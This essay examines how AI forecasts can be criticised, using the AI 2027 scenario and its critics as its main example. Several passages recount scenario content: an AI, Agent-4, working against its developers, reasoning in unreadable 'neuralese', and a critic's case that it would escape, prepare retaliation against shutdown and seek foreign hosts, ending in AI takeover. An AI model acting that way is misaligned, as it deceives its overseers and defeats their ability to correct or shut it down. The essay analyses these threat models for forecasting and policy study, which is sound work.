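# Specificity in AI forecasts and what makes a forecast open to criticism without a full scenario

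## What does it mean to criticise a forecast about AI?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) take several forms. Some people name a date for a milestone, or give a probability that it will happen by a certain year. Some build a mathematical model, and others argue in general terms that a certain kind of system will behave in a certain way. A few write scenarios, which describe one possible course of events in order and in detail, sometimes month by month. Any of these is a forecast if its author states or implies how likely the claim is.

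Scenario writers tend to find other kinds of forecast too vague to criticise. *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, says that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote it with four co-authors, added in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), that people who never write down their thoughts escape criticism when they turn out to be wrong. Some critics reply that most useful detail doesn't come as a story, and that a person can usefully criticise one claim at length without predicting nearly everything about AI and society.

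This dispute mixes two questions: whether a forecaster must supply a scenario before anyone can test the forecast, and whether a critic must supply one in return. The questions are separate, since a reader could think that Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right to write out a full scenario, given how much they ask people to believe, and still think that a critic who finds a bad step in their argument doesn't have to supply anything more.

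Sun also usefully separates debate over the predictions in AI 2027 from debate over scenarios as a medium. Critics may be right that month-by-month stories make one future look too certain, but that doesn't settle whether the predictions are any good.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It makes a good running example because the story, the accompanying models and the criticism are all public. Kokotajlo led the work with Eli Lifland, who had a strong record in forecasting competitions, and Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

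In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has a system that outdoes its best human coders, and research accelerates again. By autumn the company's researchers have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Somebody leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company and government people has to decide whether to carry on.

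The story then splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and reaches superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) in December 2027, and in 2030 AI systems that no human controls kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company successfully switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, praises the scenario but finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Lifland more or less concedes the point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview. He recalled that the team had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on two or three months being enough to make the AI safe, but couldn't produce one that seemed realistic.

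A side panel of numerical forecasts accompanies the text. There are also summary figures for 2026, including $35 billion in annual revenue for OpenBrain and 38 gigawatts of peak power for AI worldwide. Research supplements cover computing power, timelines, "takeoff" (how fast AI improves after it automates coding), the goals AI systems might acquire, and security.

Only some of the supplements came first and supplied material for the story. Lifland explained that the computing forecasts went more or less straight into it, and that the list of possible AI goals was used in much the same way. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story by a year would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Showing that the timelines model is wrong therefore weakens the published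 justification for the date, but the date started out as Kokotajlo's judgement, and criticising that judgement would need a separate argument.

The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the one they thought most likely when they published. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. Lifland's median for an AI that beats the best human coders, for example, was 2030. The authors added a note about this to the site in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. They have kept revising their forecasts since. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using its coding AIs.

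### What a critic can get hold of

A scenario of this length contains claims of very different sorts, and a critic can pick up one without the others.

The mechanism is the causal process that the forecast relies on. In AI 2027, it is AI speeding up AI research. AI 2027 measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of work with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as 1.5 weeks without it. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 4 once AI has automated coding in March 2027, and about 50 by September. A critic can use evidence about experiments, computing power and bottlenecks to assess whether automated coding would make research four times as fast, without having to judge other parts of the scenario, such as Chinese spying.

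A threshold is a level of capability or effect that is meant to be observable when crossed. The most important one here is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The story reaches this threshold in March 2027, and in August it has an AI that does the same for every cognitive task in AI research.

Most of the details in AI 2027 matter little to its forecast. In the story, JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had picked a best guess and was not trying to argue for it, and removing that detail would change little else. The story's use of "neuralese", AI reasoning that takes place in long strings of numbers instead of readable text, matters more. OpenBrain's systems start using it in March 2027, which makes it harder for humans to see what the systems are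 doing. According to AI 2027, if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misaligned goals will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

That makes unreadable reasoning a load-bearing detail, meaning that a main claim would be considerably less likely if the detail were wrong. The main claim here is the AI takeover; the date depends less on this detail. The forecast also lists substitutes that could play the same role in the plot, such as AI systems thinking in an efficient artificial language. So a critic has to say which claim a detail supports and show that nothing else would support that claim in its place.

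A crux is a claim whose truth or falsity would substantially change someone's forecast. Unlike a load-bearing detail, it is specific to the person making the forecast. Two people can expect superhuman AI in the same year for different reasons, so the same news can change one person's forecast but not the other's. Often neither has written down their crux.

### Armstrong and Sotala's toolbox

The problem of unstated assumptions is older than AI 2027. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They sorted predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field, such as the claim that AI is impossible without some new idea. By "scenario" they meant a conditional claim, which is much less detailed than AI 2027. Their example, which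 a critic can attack as it stands, was the economist Robin Hanson's claim that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.

They also sorted predictions by method, from causal models and trend lines to philosophical argument and plain expert judgement. Two years later, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) turned the scheme into a set of tools and applied them to five well-known cases. Roughly, a critic extracts a claim that could turn out false and identifies the assumptions it needs, including ones its author never noticed making. The critic then brings in evidence where there is any and checks how much still depends on judgement.

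One assumption that Armstrong and colleagues make explicit is a good example of a crux. Some people think AI needs only "grind", meaning more effort and computing power, so they can extend a trend line to a date. Others think it needs new insights, and Armstrong and colleagues compare predicting when those will come to predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two people who disagree about what AI needs can argue about the year without ever discussing that disagreement.

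Even when a forecast is written as a story, a critic must first extract its claims. Armstrong and colleagues did this with Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which contains conversations with Molly, a woman living through the coming century. "A story is neither a prediction nor evidence for some particular future", they write, but they found two testable claims in the conversations: that people will perceive feelings in AI systems even when those systems are quite unlike humans, and that social ties between humans and AI will hold a mixed society together.

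The most quoted result of the 2012 paper, that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for experts. The column used to separate the groups recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which describes the prediction's method. Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, yet *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the finding. The finding that forecasters tend to put AI a couple of decades away has held up better. When Armstrong redid the chart with correct groups, AI researchers and futurists still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he warned that the data were very sparse.

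### Five ways to fault a forecast

A forecast can fail because it claims more than its argument supports. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design, even one whose only goal was to play chess, would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues accept that such drives could emerge, but point out that showing they very likely would requires extra premises that Omohundro hadn't established, for instance that a system would gain more than it risked by turning itself into a strict maximiser of some goal. Finding this gap required only a close reading of the argument.

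A premise can also conflict with what people can already observe. In AI 2027, one company is clearly in front and its rivals are three to nine months behind. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critic objected in one paragraph that OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner and no longer was. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that he had "updated against this aspect", but still thought it a reasonable guess because one company might well pull ahead again within a few years.

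Another way to test a model is to apply it to unusual conditions and see whether it produces nonsense. Kurzweil proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns" to describe the pace of biological evolution, technology and computing. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether the law would have survived small changes to history. A meteor strike could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. Claiming that the law would have held anyway means rejecting much of accepted biology and history. A narrower law that covers only modern computing is more believable, because it's hard to imagine the last fifty years of technological civilisation without exponential growth in computers.

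One way to criticise a forecast is to show that a rival account fits the same facts better. In 1965 AI researchers took their early successes as a sign of more to come. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw in the same record a cycle of quick initial success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He also gave reasons for the difficulty, such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguous language. He was largely right, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

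Finally, the event may fail to occur, which is the only one of the five that requires waiting. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves, but it took decades longer. Waiting doesn't always give such a clear result. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true, while an investigation that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108.

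A missed date is also weak evidence against someone who gave it modest odds. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, that will count heavily against anyone who was sure of one, and less against Lifland, whose median is 2030. Readers can also start checking a scenario before all its dates have passed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027.

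Criticising a forecast in advance takes less effort and can still affect decisions, but the criticism can also be wrong. The Dartmouth organisers were leading experts with a careful, well-divided plan, while Dreyfus was an outsider who compared their field to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth forecast should have looked more reliable. They still recommend their tools as a source of weak evidence.

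## Does more detail make a forecast easier to test?

The AI 2027 team hoped that detail would provoke disagreement. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Scott Alexander as hoping that readers would find the scenario specific enough to call it "totally wrong" and produce a better one themselves. Lunt responded with a set of rival predictions.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument that detail helps critics. He argued that the more information a claim contains, the easier it is to test and the less likely it is to be true.

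### Content and probability

Suppose one person predicts rain on Friday, and another predicts rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday. The longer forecast contains more information and has more ways to fail, since a wet Saturday would refute it and leave the shorter one standing. It is also less probable. Whenever the longer forecast comes true the shorter one does too, so the longer one can't be the likelier of the two. For any two statements A and B,

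P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

If the chance of rain on Friday is 70%, and the chance of a fine Saturday after a wet Friday is 60%, then the chance of both is 42%.

Popper concluded that scientists who want informative theories can't also aim for highly probable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces his view to a contrast that struck him as a young man. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, and astronomers observing the 1919 eclipse could have found that it doesn't. Popper thought the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler were compatible with anything a person might do. A forecast that AI will "transform society in the coming decades" has the same weakness, because almost any future would fit it.

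But Popper didn't think an improbable theory deserves belief. In a footnote, he says the theorist chooses the hypothesis "most worthy of further critical discussion (rather than of acceptance)". By that standard, the detail in AI 2027 is a reason to examine it but not to believe it.

Any detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, including one in which AI progress stalls. Twenty independent details with a 90% chance each have only a 12% chance of all being right, and AI 2027 contains far more than twenty. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Lifland that many unlikely concrete things will happen however the world turns out. Critics who object that a detailed scenario is unlikely are therefore correct, but their objection is not a reason to prefer a different detailed scenario.

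The improbability of a detailed story is also weak evidence against its main claim, which can usually come true in many ways. If an AI takeover could happen in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, any one story would be 99.5% likely to be wrong, but the chance of a takeover would be 50%. The story's improbability matters if the takeover can happen only in that way, or if someone is more confident in the whole story than the probabilities of its parts justify, which vivid detail can encourage.

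Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said specific hypotheses are worth having even when each one is unlikely. The team tried to depict what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as the timing, whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable.

His example is the AI systems' goals. In the story, the systems come to value things useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The team depicted it anyway because they wanted to force themselves to name specific goals, and any goals they named would have been unlikely.

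Lifland and his co-authors were unsure even about the extinction in the race ending. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and he said many of the others were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. A reader who thinks the AI would leave people alive may therefore still agree with Lifland about the takeover.

### When a detail fails

A scientific theory of the sort that interested Popper logically implies its predictions, so if a prediction is false, something in the theory is wrong. A scenario's main claim doesn't imply most of the details. The writer has joined them to it with "and", and if "A and B" is false because B is false, A may still be true. In a similar case that Popper mentions, Columbus's discovery of America supported the theory that the earth is round but refuted the theory of its size on which he had based his route to India.

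How much a failed detail should lower anyone's confidence in the main claim depends on two numbers: how likely the detail was if the claim is true, and how likely it was if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them. With C for the claim and D for the detail,

P(C given not D) = P(not D given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(not D given C) × P(C) + P(not D given not C) × P(not C)].

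Suppose a forecast's main claim has a probability of 50%, and one detail in its story has a 40% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it's false. The detail then has a 60% chance of failing if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it's false. Because the claim started at 50%, its probability after the detail fails is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. A critic who shows that the detail is wrong has therefore shown that the full story is false, but has lowered the probability of the main claim by only about four percentage points.

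Now suppose the detail has a 0.95 chance of happening if the claim is true, and still 0.3 if it's false. If the detail doesn't happen, the claim's probability falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.7), or about 7%, so the claim depends heavily on this detail. The table adds two more cases, again starting from 50%.

| Chance of the detail if the claim is true | Chance of the detail if the claim is false | Claim after the detail fails | Claim after the detail comes true |
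|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 46% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 7% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 33% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 54% | 43% |

If a detail has a 0.95 chance of occurring when a forecast's main claim is true and a 0.90 chance when it's false, getting that detail right is very weak evidence for the claim. A scenario can contain many correct details like this without its main claim becoming much more credible.

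The failure of a detail also does little to weaken the main claim if the detail was unlikely even assuming the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, if a detail had at most a 20% chance on that assumption, its failure can't lower the claim's probability from 50% to below 44%. So if Lifland's rough figure for the AI goals also holds for futures in which AI takes over, disproving those goals would only slightly weaken the forecast of a takeover.

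The AI Futures Project's replies to its early critics suggest which details matter. When Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova discussed on their podcast whether AI could manipulate people, Silver was sceptical. The AI Futures Project replied that its big-picture forecast would be the same even if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation.

Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit and LessWrong, criticised a much more important part of the timelines model, its "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle takes less time than the one before. He said the trend was so strong that the model would predict human-level AI within a few years even if the starting point were as incapable as "a sloth with an abacus". The AI Futures Project conceded that the implementation was quick and dirty, and that it should have made clearer how heavily the trend influenced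 its conclusions. It added that a second forecast, which depended much less on the trend, had influenced its views more.

Sometimes a forecast's main claim becomes more likely if one of its details is wrong. In the slowdown ending, the company locks the shared memory bank that Agent-4 uses, and Agent-4 doesn't fight back. Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why it wouldn't, since it could probably tell it had been caught. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good objection and suggested several ways the events might still make sense. He also pointed out that the race ending already depicts what would happen if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble. So if Wei Dai is right, the forecast of a takeover becomes more plausible, at the expense of the hopeful slowdown ending.

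The AI Futures Project ran into a related problem when it invited sceptics to bet against it. Most of the offers were in effect bets on whether there would be an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid improvement in AI driven by AI doing AI research, in 2027 or 2028. A scenario with a hundred details can contain far fewer than a hundred separate tests, because many of the details will come true or fail together. The team asked instead for conditional bets of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen". Such a bet gets each side to estimate how likely X is if there's an intelligence explosion. To use Bayes' rule to judge whether X is evidence for one, they would also have to estimate how likely X is without it.

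### Which assumption to blame

A prediction often depends on several assumptions. If it fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

If no superhuman coder appears by the date a forecaster gave, the forecaster and a critic can disagree about why. As Lifland explained to AXRP, the original timelines forecast had two main components. One was the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The other was how long that horizon would have to be before AI could fully automate coding. Either could be wrong, and so could a background assumption, such as that no war would interrupt the supply of chips.

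Popper held that critics have to take some things for granted while they question others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that they can never be certain they are questioning the right thing, but thought that repeated tests usually show where the error is. Here, a further test is whether the time horizon grew as forecast. If it did and coding still wasn't automated, the forecaster probably underestimated how long a horizon AI would need. If the horizon fell short, the growth forecast was wrong, and one can then check whether a lack of chips explains it.

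Popper also thought that people could abuse this freedom to choose which assumption to give up. He accused Marxists of rescuing their failed predictions by adding hypotheses just to make the theory fit the facts again. To prevent this, he wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. An AI forecaster's claim that a war would delay everything by several years is much easier to assess if it's made in advance than if the forecaster brings up the war only after the forecast date has passed.

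### Most likely stories and median dates

A scenario can also mislead readers by leaving events out. A reader, Yitzi, answered AI 2027 with an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen, and supposed that each of the three shocks had a 30% chance. Each would then be less likely than not, so a scenario made of the most likely events omits all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

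Three possible shocks give eight combinations, and the one with no shocks is still the most likely, at 34%. Each combination with exactly one shock has a probability of about 15%, and Yitzi's, with all three, has about 3%. A writer who has to choose one combination should therefore leave out the shocks. But the chance of at least one shock is 66%, so a reader who plans on none will probably be wrong. That figure assumes the shocks are independent, which seems doubtful, since a war over Taiwan could easily crash the stock market too. If the three shocks always came together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%.

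Lifland made a similar point to AXRP about very surprising events. If there is a 3% chance of one each month, a writer who always depicts the most likely month will never include any, but the chance of at least one over 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. He thought AI 2027 probably should have included more surprises, although critics could have objected to each one as improbable.

Shocks like these partly explain why the authors' median dates were later than their most likely year. A war or a crash would mostly cause delays of uncertain length, which spreads probability thinly over many later years. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never, with no single later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks 2027 will probably end without the milestone.

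Readers who miss this difference can end up arguing against a view nobody holds. Lunt called the AI 2027 predictions "way off". A commenter under *My AI Predictions for 2027*, apparently one of the AI 2027 authors, took Lunt to be saying basically that timelines are longer than 2027, and replied that "we actually all agree on that". The commenter then asked by what date Lunt thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder.

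A story in which each step takes a typical amount of time can also finish too early. In his AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for AI that automates coding and 2035 for AI that beats top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. Those medians are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years. He explained that this happens when one adds quantities that have a small chance of being very large.

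Suppose a project has two consecutive, independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a writer who uses medians will describe a two-year project. But the chance that both steps go quickly is only 36%, and otherwise the project takes at least eleven years. The median for the whole project is therefore eleven years, even though neither step in the two-year story looks unusually fast.

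### How to reward precision

Readers can prefer precise forecasts without rewarding people for sounding precise. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A forecast is sharp if it concentrates its probability on a narrow range of outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Readers can judge sharpness from the forecast alone, but they need to know the outcomes to check calibration.

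A simulation of 10,000 imaginary forecasts, explained by analogy with weather forecasting, shows why calibration isn't enough. The ideal forecaster knows the current state of the atmosphere and gives a fairly narrow range of outcomes. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the current state and always gives the same broad range, based on the long-run record. A common test of calibration checks, for example, that a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast range. Both forecasters pass it, and so do two others whose forecasts are distorted. The test alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster to the climatological one.

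Calibration is also hard to check for the arrival of superhuman AI, which can happen only once. A scoring rule gives a number for a single forecast and outcome. The rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and Gneiting and colleagues note that proper rules take account of both calibration and sharpness. One of the simplest proper rules is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or below, and closer to zero is better.

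Suppose an event will certainly happen in one of five years. A bold forecaster gives 60% to one year and 10% to each of the other four, while a cautious forecaster gives 20% to each.

| | The bold forecaster's favourite year is right | One of the other four years is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| Cautious forecaster | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The bold forecaster scores 1.10 points more than the cautious one if right and 0.69 points less if wrong. Concentrating on one year therefore raises the expected score only if that year's real chance is above about 39%. If all five years are equally likely, the bold forecaster has an expected score of −1.94, lower than the cautious forecaster's −1.61.

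Exaggeration also lowers the expected score, from −1.23 to −1.54 if the bold forecaster believes the 60% but claims 90% and splits the remaining 10% evenly.

A story without probabilities can't get a sensible log score. Treating it as certain gives every other outcome a probability of zero, so one wrong detail would make its score minus infinity. The probabilities the authors state outside the story are much easier to score. In early 2026, Lifland told AXRP he thought Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance to human-level AI by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that forecast scores −0.22, and a sceptic who said 1% scores −0.01. If it does, the forecast scores −1.61 and the sceptic scores −4.61.

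## What does a full scenario reveal, and what does it distort?

Writing a scenario can test a plan as well as a forecast. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project (the team behind AI 2027) suggests that anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The team calls this "scenario scrutiny" and treats an inability to write the story as a serious warning sign. A convincing story doesn't prove that the policy is good. The team compares it to the blueprint and cost estimates in a building firm's bid, which help a client reject unrealistic bids but don't oblige the client to accept any of the others.

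### What writing the story can expose

Some proposals turn out to have very little content when someone tries to describe them happening. For example, a person might call for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can) and then find that they have an attractive phrase but no specific idea of how it would happen.

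Other proposals depend on a poor analogy. People suggest retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, because workers replaced by earlier machines moved into new kinds of work. But if AI can do all knowledge work, the writer has to decide which jobs the retrained workers will go to, how many such jobs there are, and how soon AI will solve robotics and take those as well.

Many people propose strategies for beating China to AGI without explaining what happens next. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines that America wins and China starts a crash programme to catch up within a year. America could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, asking the United Nations to ban them, or just enjoying the economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different scenario.

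People who propose policies can also forget that others have their own interests, so the team asks whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever serves them best. Countries that sign an AI treaty, for example, would be racing without it, so they will probably look for ways out. A reader objected that this test works badly for leaders like Donald Trump, who might change policy over a public insult that didn't affect American interests. The team allows characters to act against their interests, as long as the writer explains why.

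The most convincing example comes from the team's own drafting. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story, and changed their minds about what governments should prioritise now. Putting the events in order showed that this work had to start well before the crisis that would make anyone want the treaty, which is harder to see without a story than the need for verification itself.

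A story can also show that a policy misses the main problem. The team imagines AI 2027 with laws in force that make AI companies liable for harm. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its research but isn't sure the model is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't help OpenBrain decide whether to carry on.

Supporters of liability could answer that they are more worried about people misusing AI, or that they only meant liability as one part of a larger package. The team accepts both answers, and suggests that supporters ask how much they had to change their usual picture of the future before liability made a difference. But the example will only persuade people who already find AI 2027 plausible, and someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion learns very little about liability from it.

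### When the writers can't finish the story

The AI 2027 team failed to write a realistic ending with a long slowdown, which shows how hard such results are to interpret. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty was geopolitical, because a long pause required assumptions about governments that the team didn't believe. He thought this was valuable to know.

The writers' failure to find a plausible route to a long slowdown may be valuable, but it isn't clear what they learned from it. Perhaps no such route exists, or perhaps one does and they didn't think of it or knew too little about diplomacy to find it believable. Or perhaps they had already ruled it out when they wrote the earlier chapters. By the time the slowdown ending begins, China has stolen an advanced model and is only a few months behind, and nobody has built good tools for verifying a pause. Being unable to write a long slowdown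 from there is weak evidence about whether one was possible in 2025.

A later scenario by largely the same people suggests that the earlier chapters were at least part of the problem. In the later one, which has a ten-year slowdown, they started the diplomacy earlier, added verification technology, and assumed an unusually wise American government.

Getting other people to try would also help. The AI Futures Project runs a role-playing game based on AI 2027, in which 8 to 14 players spend about four hours in roles such as the US president, China and the head of the leading company. By spring 2025 it had run about 30 games. If groups of players with different views kept getting stuck at the same point, one writer's blind spot would be a less likely cause, although the organisers' rules could still be responsible. Max Harms, who wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027*, asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics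 on how the games had ended.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the scenario with the long slowdown, in July 2026. The team presented it as a recommendation, "Plan A", and not a prediction. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

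Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains its rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government is assumed to make only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that would benefit them. The authors therefore put much of their effort into explaining why China would agree to a deal. They argue that China shares many of America's fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

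Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume China hides the other 1.5% and uses those chips to train the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Alexander, they calculate this secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

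That calculation helps set the pace of the plan, since the two countries have to get what they want from the deal before the secret project succeeds. The deal might also collapse. Alexander points to the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them, and to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. As chips and algorithms improve, people will also eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. So in the story the two countries develop AI about as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then pause and use it to work on making superintelligence safe.

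AI 2040 has to choose a speed, unlike a general call to "slow down", and its reasons for that choice include numbers that a critic can check. For instance, if investigators would miss 10% of the chips, the secret project might finish much sooner, and the plan would have to move faster or find more chips. An expert on chip supply could make this objection without a view on what superintelligence would do.

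Mixing advice with prediction also makes a scenario harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, criticised its framing because readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Many other readers had the same trouble. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two, and Mowshowitz thinks any story has to mix hopes with realism somehow.

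Another reader, Marius Hobbhahn, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work. On reflection, he decided this was because the problem is hard, and Plan A was the best plan available. Both reactions can be correct. If every plan is unlikely to work, showing that one is unlikely to work doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Objections that needed the story

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet even in the race ending, medicine advances so fast that people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin leaves aside the dates and whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. His objection would be hard to make against the bare claim that superintelligence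 could defeat humanity.

In that ending, the AI spreads its bioweapons quietly and triggers them later. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of three, and modest boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He also expects constant genetic monitoring to detect new viruses before they spread everywhere. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can install some filters and sensors. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that was already doing well, if they created a good chance that an attack would partly fail.

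The takeover depends on the difference in power between the leading AI and everybody else, and becomes much less likely if other people have strong AI on their side. The bioweapon is not essential to it. Lifland told AXRP that the team thought the outcome was "overdetermined" once everyone deferred to misaligned AIs that ran everything, and that the bioweapon was simply the method they picked.

Buterin admits that his defences work only under certain conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, or to control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist. In the story, these conditions have mostly failed by 2030. People have handed nearly all practical control to AI, and the misaligned American and Chinese systems have agreed to build a successor that serves them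 both. So the underlying disagreement is about whether any powerful AI would still be working for humans by then, because defences like air filters wouldn't help much otherwise.

Harms objects to different parts of the story. AI 2027 keeps Agent-4 in its data centre and suggests it has no reason to do anything as dramatic as escape. Harms replies that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027 online, so it will know that a committee may be about to shut it down. He expects it to escape as a precaution, prepare retaliation in case anyone turns it off, and look for countries willing to host it. He also doubts that Trump or Xi Jinping would worry about misalignment as much as they do in the slowdown ending, and expects both the US and China to cheat on any deal.

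These objections are serious for the slowdown ending, which works only if people can still shut Agent-4 down. They don't challenge anything the takeover forecast depends on. Like Wei Dai's question about the same AI, they make a takeover look more likely if they are right. Harms also thinks a superintelligence wouldn't need a bioweapon, but he agrees that humans would lose control and writes that none of his disagreements "changes the big picture". The objections matter more to someone who reads the slowdown ending as a guide to what governments should do.

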